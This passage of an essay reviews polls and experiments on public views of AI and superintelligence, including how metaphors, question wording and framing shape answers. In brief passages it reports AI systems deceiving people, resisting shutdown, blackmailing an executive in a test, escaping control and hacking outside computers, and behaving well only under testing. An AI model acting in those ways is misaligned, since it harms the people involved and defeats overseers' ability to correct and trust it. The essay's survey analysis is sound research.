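|---|---|
| 10% each | A tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife; a brain |
| 9% | A search engine |
| 8% each | An assistant; a robot |
| 7% | A computer |
| 5% each | A library; a force that will shape the future |
| 4% each | A genie or fortune teller; a mirror; a child |
| 3% each | A synthesizer, which combines things into something new; a teacher |
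| 2% each | A friend; a growing life form; an animal; an unexplored place, such as the ocean |
| 1% each | A god; a character from folklore |
| 0.5% | A thief |

Hardly any of these comparisons resemble the ones in primers. None of the 20 groups is about aliens, bombs or viruses. Some participants did compare AI to a genie, but they mostly meant that its abilities seem magical. Few had in mind Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, who ruins the world by taking a wish literally.

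People may still have been afraid of AI, since the question was about how it works, not where it might lead. Someone can think of ChatGPT as a calculator and still consider its successors dangerous. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023) reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults in May 2023, the month Cheng and colleagues began, 61% said AI could threaten the future of civilisation.

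Movies seem to come up more when the question is about risk. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told interviewer Wiblin that a notable share of open-ended answers mentioned them. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who brought up *The Terminator* and said "people relate to that". His main worry, though, was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

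Over the period, more people described AI as a teacher, a friend, an assistant or a god, and fewer as a computer or a search engine. Cheng and colleagues scored how human-like, warm and competent each answer made AI sound. For human-likeness, they used a language model to test whether "he" or "she" fitted the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher", so a teacher counts as human-like. For warmth and competence, they compared each answer with lists of words that earlier research had linked to those qualities. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%.

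The scoring is crude. It rated "It grinds my gears" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Such errors may partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but the 41% is a change in a score and doesn't mean people felt 41% warmer towards AI.

People who described AI as a brain or a god tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it. The 57 people who described it as a thief tended to trust it less. But metaphors explain only a small part of the differences between people. Age, gender, race, the month and how often someone used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. The type of metaphor added 3 percentage points and the three scores added another 6, leaving almost four-fifths unexplained.

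The study also does not show that the metaphors caused the trust. A person may call a chatbot an assistant because it has already been useful. Participants gave their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, and may have wanted their answers to match.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that thinking of AI as a tool may be more accurate than thinking of it as a genie or a god, because warm and human-like images may lead people to rely on it too much. Writers of primers tend to worry instead that people who think of AI as a tool won't take its dangers seriously. Both could be right, because trusting a chatbot's answers is different from trusting that its successors will stay under control.

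### Whether people know the terms

Nobody seems to have published a survey that tests whether people know what "AGI" or "superintelligence" means. Pollsters have instead asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI in general, which doesn't show whether they could tell AGI from a chatbot. Barron's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2025) reports that 12% of Americans thought they knew a great deal about AI, 35% a good amount, 34% just some and 17% hardly anything.

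One poll included a quiz in which participants judged whether AI could already do various things or when it might be able to. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran the poll for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and presented the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Of the 2,000 adults polled, 24% got a high score, 61% a moderate one and 15% a low one. Among high scorers, 79% thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

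This looks like evidence that understanding AI makes people more concerned about it, but the result is partly built into the quiz. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who believes these things has a reason to worry and also gets a higher score. When people rated their own knowledge instead, the pattern was quite different. Those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were among the likeliest to support unrestricted development, with 46% in favour. (They may have known more, or only thought so.)

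The quiz didn't cover the terms either. Bryson Gillette wrote its own descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI", which roughly correspond to the second and third stages of the three-stage model. People did distinguish between the two after reading the descriptions. While 17% thought expert-level AI should never be developed, 30% thought the same of superhuman AI.

In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), FLI described the survey as, to its knowledge, the first large public one on attitudes to systems "often referred to as" AGI and superintelligence. But the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, had commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans on the subject in September 2023. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Its writer defined superintelligence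 as a system smarter than humans and added that companies call this AGI, which merges two stages that primers treat as separate. Pollsters therefore can't assume that everyone means the same thing by "superintelligence".

### The polls side by side

In at least six polls in September and October 2026, pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI or whether anyone should build superintelligence. The progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the result. Politico commissioned a six-country poll from Public First, a London research firm, and *Poll* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, gives the American figures. CBS News published its poll in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and Quinnipiac University published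 its poll in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Bryson Gillette returned to the subject with a survey of voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described the survey shortly before the midterm elections. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC conducted the poll reported in the Los Angeles Times article. The table adds FLI's 2025 poll for comparison.

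| Poll | Date and sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for FLI | 29 September to 5 October 2025; 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, superhuman AI should be developed | 30% never; 34% only after proof that it is safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Data for Progress | Published in early September 2026; over 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose the bill | 68% support; 25% oppose |
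| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults, and over 2,000 people in each of five other countries | Pause the development of more advanced AI, or continue it | US: 48% pause; 31% continue; 22% don't know |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026; Americans | What should happen to AI development | Slow it but don't stop it, as the headline puts it |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Which of four options on pace comes closest to your view | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
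| Bryson Gillette | End of September 2026; 1,000 registered US voters | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| AP-NORC | Published in October 2026; US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |

The Los Angeles Times reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Data for Progress found a smaller partisan gap, with 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans in favour of the bill.

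### Pause, slow, stop and ban

The options a pollster offers seem to affect the answers at least as much as the word used for the policy. When Politico offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48% of Americans chose the pause. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac published the results of a question with four options. Only 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", even though that is close to a pause.

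The difference probably comes from people who want AI to slow down. They had their own option in Quinnipiac's poll, and 47% chose it. In Politico's poll they had to pick a side or say they didn't know. If all of Quinnipiac's 30% would have chosen Politico's pause, about 18 of the 47 points would also have had to go to the pause to match Politico's result. The calculation is rough because the samples and dates differ, but it shows how the same person could count as a supporter of a pause in one poll and an opponent of stopping in the other.

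Support for the pause in Politico's poll was similar in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. In each country, 45% to 51% of respondents favoured it, while 31% to 40% favoured continued development.

More people support a pause when the question offers no alternative. FLI asked people to rate several approaches separately, and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Small changes in wording also affect support. In April 2023, after a public letter had called for a six-month pause, almost 70% of people in one YouGov poll endorsed the idea, as Reason reported. That month, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, tried to replicate YouGov's work by asking 2,444 adults a more neutral question. It found 51% support, compared with 58% to 61% under YouGov's wordings. The YouGov and Rethink Priorities polls took place within a few weeks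 of each other, so events are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

Support for a ban varies even more. In FLI's poll, 30% supported a permanent ban, and another 34% chose a middle option of building superhuman AI only after someone has shown that it is safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the two groups separately, while FLI's own summary adds them up to 64%.

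When a poll has no middle option, people who would accept a safe superintelligence have to decide whether to oppose superintelligence in general. In September 2026, 58% of voters told Bryson Gillette that they opposed companies building it. Many of them might have chosen "only if it is safe" if the poll had offered it. The question about the Sanders–Casar bill got the highest figure, 68%, but it combined two policies, so someone who wanted a temporary pause and had no opinion about a permanent ban had to accept or reject both.

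The bill also concerns a particular kind of superintelligence, which Common Dreams describes as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut it down. An obedient superintelligence would not fit this description. The article doesn't quote Data for Progress's question, but if voters heard a similar description, they learned that the AI was dangerous before they said whether to ban it. Few people want AI that they can't switch off. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that voters of both parties wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down.

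The mention of resistance to shutdown may not be the only reason for the ten-point gap between 58% and 68%. The two polls also used different samples, and their questions differ in whether they ask about a law or about what companies do, and in whether they include a pause. Nobody can work out from these two polls how much any one of these differences contributed.

### What people read before they answer

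Pollsters have to explain superintelligence before asking about it, in effect giving respondents a very short primer. In 2026, Bryson Gillette told voters that the term means AI that outdoes people at almost everything, and gave strategy, persuasion and scientific research as examples. This description is close to Bostrom's definition and includes nothing about whether such a machine would be dangerous, although the word "persuasion" might worry some people.

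The explanation in FLI's poll was much longer. It listed six abilities of superhuman AI, such as planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations", and named two companies that intend to build it. Participants also read that, according to many AI researchers, the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. The explanation ended with supporters' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks. Participants then rated lists of benefits and risks before saying whether anyone should develop the technology.

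The ending is balanced, but the claim about weeks is a contested forecast that would alarm most people. A reader new to the subject had no way of knowing that many experts expect a slower transition. Even after reading the claim, few participants thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

The response options may have affected the results more than the descriptions did. FLI gave respondents a long explanation that included extreme risks, then asked a question with a middle option, and 30% chose never to build the technology. Bryson Gillette's 2026 poll used a shorter, milder definition and offered no middle option, and 58% were opposed. If alarming descriptions were the main influence, FLI's figure should have been the higher of the two. But the polls are a year apart, and opinion may have changed in between.

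Some poll questions include the danger in their wording. In September 2025, the Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the advocacy group Demand Progress published, asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, such as "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users", and 63% said yes. A single dangerous use would make "yes" correct, so "no" is very hard to defend. The survey also asked whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release. If people answered this straight after thinking about nuclear weapons and blackmail, they were probably more inclined to agree.

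Extra information doesn't always increase support for caution. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked people whether they wanted to slow AI down or speed it up, using a short and a more detailed version of the question. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 72% preferred slowing it down in both versions, but the share who preferred speeding it up rose from 8% in the short version to 15% in the detailed one. The detail seems to have led some undecided people to favor speeding AI up.

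### The pull of "yes"

People tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, especially when they have no firm opinion. Survey researchers call this agreement bias. It is likely to be strong on superintelligence, which many people have never had to think about.

In October 2026, Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI regulation, asked over 3,000 likely voters in three states whether AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that 65% agreed in Iowa, 61% in Michigan and 60% in Ohio. A majority might also have agreed with the opposite statement, that humanity will survive whatever happens with AI, but nobody seems to have asked about it.

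Pollsters can avoid agreement bias by making people choose between opposing answers, so that there is no single statement to agree with. In a May 2023 Quinnipiac poll that did this, 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023).

But pollsters can also bias a choice through its wording. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) reports a poll by the market research firm Harris in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right, even if it takes longer, rather than rush and risk mistakes. Options described with words such as "careful" and "right" are easy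 to support because they leave out how much slower AI development would be and what people would have to give up.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll used a better method. It compared mandatory safety standards with several alternatives in turn, and voters chose the standards every time. The institute favours regulation, but this result probably doesn't depend on one badly chosen alternative.

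People can also answer without considering each question separately by expressing a general attitude, as they probably did when FLI asked about reasons not to develop superhuman AI. 66% thought that potential extinction was a good reason, but 61% thought the same of the "transformation of human society and values", which is much less serious, and the other four risks all scored between 64% and 66%. FLI ranked the reasons and emphasised the top ones, but most of the differences are smaller than the poll's margin of error of 2.2 points.

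Oddly, about 23% of respondents called extinction a bad reason not to build superhuman AI. Some may have thought extinction was too unlikely to matter. Others were probably confused by a question that asked whether a bad outcome was a good reason not to do something.

Campaigners paid for some of these polls, but the evidence that most Americans want more regulation of AI is strong, because polls with different sponsors and wordings agree on it. Quinnipiac, which does not campaign on AI, found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if that slowed development, compared with the 73% in FLI's poll who supported slow, heavily regulated development. The evidence about a ban on superintelligence is weaker, because the result depends so much on the options respondents are given.

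### Concern and priority

Polls also combine different degrees of concern. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports Politico's finding that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. The figure combines the 17% who thought this almost certain, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the last group, it would be 37%. "Moderate" may mean a one-in-three chance to one person and a one-in-a-thousand chance to another, though either risk might be worth preventing.

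In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, but only 38% were very concerned. The question included both "could" and "potentially", so respondents could say they were concerned without thinking the threat was likely.

People can also be concerned about a problem without giving it priority over others. When Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, 52% chose humans and 33% chose the agents. Most primers on superintelligence are about the danger that fewer people chose, a machine that acts against its makers' wishes.

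When AP-NORC asked what the government should do about AI, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same about protecting workers, and people could call every aim on the list important. The question therefore can't show which they would choose if a government had time for only one. (Competing with China came last, with slightly less than half.)

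*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study of 16 worries about AI in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked clearly highest. In a 2022 survey by the software company Tidio, mentioned in Reason, 52% of people chose "AI taking over the world" as the least important worry about AI, and only 5% chose AI taking people's jobs. Most people had not yet used a chatbot like ChatGPT at the time, so the order may have changed since.

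Priorities matter for policy because most policies involve trade-offs. In Politico's poll, 44% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 favoured a pause and 40% favoured continued development. Yet almost half of Trump's voters also thought that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if it had to take risks to stay ahead. A politician could therefore cite the poll as evidence that these voters support either a pause or continued development.

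Lakshya Jain, director of political data at the magazine The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will stay theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would change this.

### Polls in the middle of the news

The autumn polls came after weeks of alarming news. Common Dreams mentions reports of AI agents escaping human control and hacking into outside computers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that many of his colleagues privately feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. The Blaze reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote in favour of a slowdown, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Quinnipiac's summary of its poll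 opens with the recent warnings about rogue agents.

High fear after such a month could come from the word "superintelligence", the pollster's description, the hacking or the warnings, and a single poll can't separate them. The polls also followed different news. Data for Progress published its result the day after Coxon resigned, so it had probably finished most of its interviews before people heard about him. Politico conducted its interviews after he resigned.

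Older polls give some idea of how much opinion had changed, if their questions are comparable. The share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast was 49% in the 2023 AIMS survey, 57% in a March 2026 poll of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), and 64% in AP-NORC's poll that October. These figures aren't directly comparable, because 19% of people in the AIMS survey and 15% in Blue Rose's were unsure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for almost everyone. Leaving out the unsure gives a fairer comparison.

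| Survey | "Too fast", all respondents | "Too fast", without the unsure |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 60% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 57% | 67% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 65% |

By this measure, opinion didn't change between March and October, despite the events of the summer. The calculation assumes that people who were unsure would have divided like everyone else, and the surveys used different wordings and samples. The polls might therefore hide a small increase, but they don't show a large one.

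Quinnipiac's polls are better evidence because they repeated the same question. In September 2026, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Barron reported that the figure was 44% in April 2025, so most of the increase came before the summer's events. But the question is about day-to-day life, so someone who had just become afraid of extinction might have given the same answer as before.

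Questions about extinction are harder to compare over time, probably because people find it easier to say that AI might threaten civilisation or survival than that it could end the human race. Reuters/Ipsos found 61% in 2023 when it asked about a threat to civilisation, almost the same as the 63% in Politico's poll. FLI cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race, about half of Quinnipiac's 73% in September 2026. If these polls all measured the same fear, it would have fallen by about two-fifths after 2023 and then doubled in 18 months, which is unlikely.

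Opposition to superintelligence also looks fairly stable. In 2023, when few people had heard of AI agents, 63% of voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. The two comparable figures from September 2026 are 58% and 68%, so neither campaigners nor their opponents can fairly treat the 68% as a reaction to the summer's events.

For *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. They still found a lack of high-quality surveys that track opinion over time. They also stress that results depend heavily on question wording, sample choice and timing.

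Even regular tracking would not completely separate the effects of language from those of events, because language was part of some events. Coxon's resignation, unlike the hacking by AI agents, became news largely because of what he wrote. To measure the effect of wording alone, pollsters need to randomly assign people to different wordings and poll both groups in the same week, so that they have seen the same news.

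## Experiments on metaphors and wording

Psychologists tested metaphors in randomized experiments before anyone did so with AI, and the best-known experiment is about crime. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city. The two versions had the same crime figures, but one called crime a beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city. Readers of the beast version were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to propose tougher enforcement, such as hiring more police. Readers of the virus version more often wanted to deal with causes such as poverty. Hardly any of the readers thought the metaphor had influenced them.

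In 2014 Gerard Steen and two colleagues ran four follow-up experiments and did not find the effect. They added a version without a metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people which measures they preferred before reading. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they read.

Changing a single metaphor will therefore probably have a small effect at most, and another team may fail to replicate it. A metaphor that supplies the reasoning of a whole message might have a larger effect. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Britta Brugman, Christian Burgers and Barbara Vis pooled the results of many experiments and treated metaphorical concepts of this kind separately from metaphorical words. The "explosion" in "intelligence explosion" is a metaphorical word, since Good's argument works without it. Russell's email from the aliens is closer to a metaphorical concept,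 because the story gives the reason for preparing early.

Researchers on AI have mostly tested other things: single sentences, whole articles, and two vocabularies for the same facts.

### One sentence about AI

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested two sentences on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. The "social progress" sentence said that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" sentence said that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". About a quarter of the participants read only the first sentence, a quarter only the second, a quarter both and a quarter neither. They then rated their support for developing AI, for public funding of AI research and for banning AI. The researchers reversed the answers about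 a ban and averaged all three ratings into a support score from 0 to 4.

The average was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the fearful one and 2.50 after neither. The hopeful and fearful groups differed significantly from each other, but not from the group that read neither sentence. People who read both averaged 2.55, which wasn't significantly different from any of the other groups.

The difference was 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary), which counts as small. In a random pair of readers, one for each sentence, the reader of the hopeful sentence would be more favourable about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences had no effect.

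Bingaman and colleagues also showed most participants pictures. Some saw an Amazon smart speaker and Apple's Siri logo, others saw two friendly-looking household robots, and others saw a Terminator and Ultron, a murderous AI from the *Avengers* films. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they did when combined with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who got the hopeful sentence with the Siri and Amazon pictures, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who got the fearful sentence with the film villains.

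That gap of almost half a point overstates the effect of pictures. With about 120 people in each of the 16 combinations, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest groups about 0.3 points apart. Still, the result makes sense, because a picture of the Terminator could suggest danger or just an enjoyable film, depending on the sentence beside it.

The fearful sentence mentioned the end of humanity but gave no reason to expect it. Everyone in the study, including the group that read neither sentence, had just read a definition of AI that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves". The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people read about AI in less human terms.

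### Whole articles

A later experiment, also in *Science Communication*, used mock news articles of just over 400 words instead of sentences. In May 2024 the researchers recruited roughly 3,000 American participants. Some read an article about AI's benefits, some read one about its risks, and a control group read only a short definition. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. On education, for instance, the benefits article promised personalised teaching, while the risks article warned that pupils might never learn to write.

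The article about risks moved people 0.67 points towards risk on a seven-point scale from "risks definitely outweigh the benefits" to the reverse. The article about benefits moved them only 0.24 points the other way. Support for federal regulation changed much less. It rose by 0.21 points among people who read about risks and did not fall among those who read about benefits.

The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so its impatient members stayed in. This difference could have affected the results. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids the problem, and the gap between them is 0.91 points.

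In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts on AI and energy. Two texts described how AI can save energy, for example in buildings, and two described how much electricity AI uses. In each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a journalist, but the source made hardly any difference.

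The texts had a large effect on what people believed about their subject, AI's impact on the environment. People rated this impact from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged about 9. The positive texts raised the average by about 21 points and the negative ones lowered it by about 29. The question closely matched what people had just read, so part of the change may just be readers repeating the message.

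The effect on policy support was again much smaller. Participants rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on the same scale, and the control group averaged about 42. The negative texts raised support by 5.4 points, less than a fifth of their effect on beliefs about the environment. The positive texts lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard, although the paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages. The 5.4-point increase was significant only under a more lenient test, which Brodeur and colleagues used because they had predicted the direction of the effect in advance.

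The positive texts did substantially raise support for one policy, subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling systems, by about 15 points. The texts were largely about saving energy in buildings, so they gave readers a direct reason to support that subsidy. Urban's posts recommend no policy, so on this evidence they would probably affect concern more than support for any particular law.

Although the negative texts were about electricity, they also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do to humanity by about 10 points. People who read any of the four texts rated themselves as slightly less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. The texts may have improved their understanding by showing them that the subject was more complicated than they thought.

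### The same facts in two vocabularies

The texts in these experiments differed in their claims as well as their wording. Testing wording alone requires keeping the claims the same, as Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did for anthropomorphic language in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Critics have long argued that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead the public about what AI is, but Hou and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had checked whether they do.

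They recruited 900 Americans without a computer science background through Prolific between January and May 2026, and kept 815 after exclusions, mainly of people who failed a reading test. Each participant answered questions about AI, read a packet of three articles seven or eight pages long, and then answered questions again. There were five packets:

- Two were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The articles were the same, but one packet used human-like wording and the other impersonal wording.
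- Two were about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as Netflix and Amazon. These also came in a human-like and an impersonal version.
- The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained warnings about AI.

The researchers edited the first four packets by changing the verbs and whether AI or a person did the action. For example, "AI is crafting content" became "AI is being used to produce content". Both versions of one article included the claim that nobody fully understands these systems, which is arguably more worrying than the wording that differed. The human-like version referred to "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the impersonal version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

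Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, covering who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. They didn't ask about support for any policy.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 8 in favour of "no effect" means that the results were eight times as probable if wording made no difference as if it made the sort of difference the researchers considered plausible. They counted anything below 3 as inconclusive, 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and more than 10 as strong evidence. An ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that an effect is absent, since a non-significant result may only mean that the study had too few participants.

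When they analysed the two technologies together, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors between about 4 and 9. It was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers. When they analysed each technology separately, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes for language models and ten for recommendation systems, and was inconclusive on the rest. The researchers also cite two earlier studies, by Inie and colleagues in 2024 and by Dorsch and Deroy in 2025, in which human-like or trust-related wording made no overall difference to how people judged AI products.

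This is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but not against a small one. The researchers first assumed that effects of up to about half a point on a five-point scale were typical. When they instead assumed effects about half as large, only two of the seven results for language models and three of the ten for recommendation systems still reached the threshold of 3. Bingaman and colleagues found a difference of just 0.18 points on a five-point scale between the effects of the two sentences they tested. This experiment would not reliably detect an effect of human-like language that small.

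In the raw averages, the wording mattered little compared with everything else. The table gives the change between the first and second surveys, in points on five-point scales.

| Packet | People | Worry about losing control | Confidence in safety testing | AI's effect on society (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, impersonal | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
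| Recommendation systems, human-like | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, impersonal | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Worry about losing control seems to have fallen in every group, including the one that read the warnings, probably because the questions changed. The first survey measured agreement with mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. The second used stronger statements, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off, and fewer people agree with stronger statements, whatever they have just read.

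Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem, since they all answered the same questions. Worry fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and by about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. The topic made a difference of 0.37 points, while the wording made a difference of 0.03 on average. For language models alone, readers of the human-like version stayed 0.12 points more worried. Critics of human-like language would expect a difference in that direction, but a gap that size could easily be chance.

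Impersonal language, such as "the model is used to generate an answer" instead of "the model answers", may also be harder to follow. Hou and colleagues began with 200 people for each of these four packets and had to exclude 38 who got the impersonal text about language models, compared with 25 who got the human-like one, though the difference might be chance.

### What the Doomsday packet changed

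Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday packet to check that a single session could change anyone's views. It was much closer to a primer than anything else in these experiments. Its first article, an excerpt from an overview of catastrophic risks, described human history as speeding up, much as Urban did, and warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The second was a newspaper report on Hinton's departure from Google. The third described a test in which an AI model facing shutdown threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

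After reading it, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. These measure how strong the evidence for a change is, not how large the change was. Opinions of AI's effect on society worsened by 0.40 points on a five-point scale.

The researchers compared this group only with itself, before and after reading. That is reasonable for the question about society, which had the same wording both times, but not for the questions about testing and control, whose wording changed. If the readers of the other four packets are the comparison group, the warnings lowered both confidence in testing and people's view of AI's effect on society by about half a point, and raised worry about losing control by about 0.4 points. Hou and colleagues called the result on control inconclusive,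 probably because the change in wording hid it.

The packet had little effect on opinions about whether users or developers are responsible for harm. The overall score for whether AI will replace human workers also stayed about the same, even though the report on Hinton mentioned jobs. The warnings seem to have affected only the beliefs they were mostly about.

The loss of confidence in testing could matter for policy. Many proposals would require companies to prove that a system is safe before they release it, and someone who has just read about an AI that behaves well only during tests might doubt that such proof is possible. That could make them favour a ban instead, or give up on regulation, but the survey included no questions about this.

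Hou and colleagues also report that the warnings made people describe AI in more human terms. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for an increase strong, but the Bayes factor is only 2.7, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

The Doomsday packet differed from the others in subject, arguments, examples, sources and tone. The experiment therefore shows that eight pages of warnings can change opinions for at least a few minutes, but not which part of the packet changed them. Only 97 people read the packet, and there was no follow-up survey a week later.

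### Advice to separate AI from human intelligence

Most primers explain superintelligence by placing machines and people on one scale. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives communicators nearly the opposite advice. The institute, an American think tank that studies how to talk about social issues, wants people to see AI as something humans make and can control. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, stating that AI isn't aware or conscious, and describing the people involved at every stage, from choosing the data to interpreting the results.

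Most of the data behind this recent guide are older. According to its methods supplement, the FrameWorks Institute ran its three survey experiments on a total of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period. These dates may not be exact, because the supplement also describes focus groups from August 2023 as a source for the messages in those experiments. The newest evidence comes from 50 interviews in August 2024.

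Participants in the experiments read a short message, then answered questions, while a control group read nothing. Two messages described the people who select data, write programs and check results. These lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%. The institute also tested metaphors for how AI picks up prejudice from its data. When people read that AI "echoes" the biases of society, agreement that biased AI causes harm rose by less than 2%, which was not significant. When the message also explained that powerful people have most of the control over society, agreement rose by 6.5%. Both messages used the same metaphor, so the added explanation probably caused the larger increase.

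These effects are small, and some may be due to chance. The institute tested 32 messages on five sets of questions, or about 160 comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, about eight of these would look statistically significant, and the supplement does not mention correcting for this. The institute also asked about support for policies such as audits and fines, but none of the effects it published to support its recommendations concern policy. It bases its claims about which solutions people favour on interviews and focus groups.

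The institute's evidence on existential fear also comes from small groups. Some participants argued at first that AI thinks for itself and might take over, and being told that AI has no consciousness seemed to reassure them. The institute counts this as a success because it believes the idea that AI is an intelligent being that threatens humanity is a misconception and distracts people from present harms such as biased policing.

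However, the argument about superintelligence does not require a conscious machine, so people who stop worrying because they learned that AI isn't conscious have done so without learning anything about that argument. The institute's advice may still be right for its own purpose, because someone who thinks AI acts entirely by itself may not realise that a company chose the data a police force relies on, and so may not think to hold the company responsible.

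The institute acknowledges that people who hear that AI is a data process without human awareness may conclude that it is objective and free of error, so it recommends explaining that data can also be biased. Another drawback is that its definition fits a program that scores loan applications better than it fits one that finds and repairs security holes by itself. Communicators who use the definition in 2026 risk giving readers an accurate idea only of older systems.

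### Why an argument does more than a metaphor

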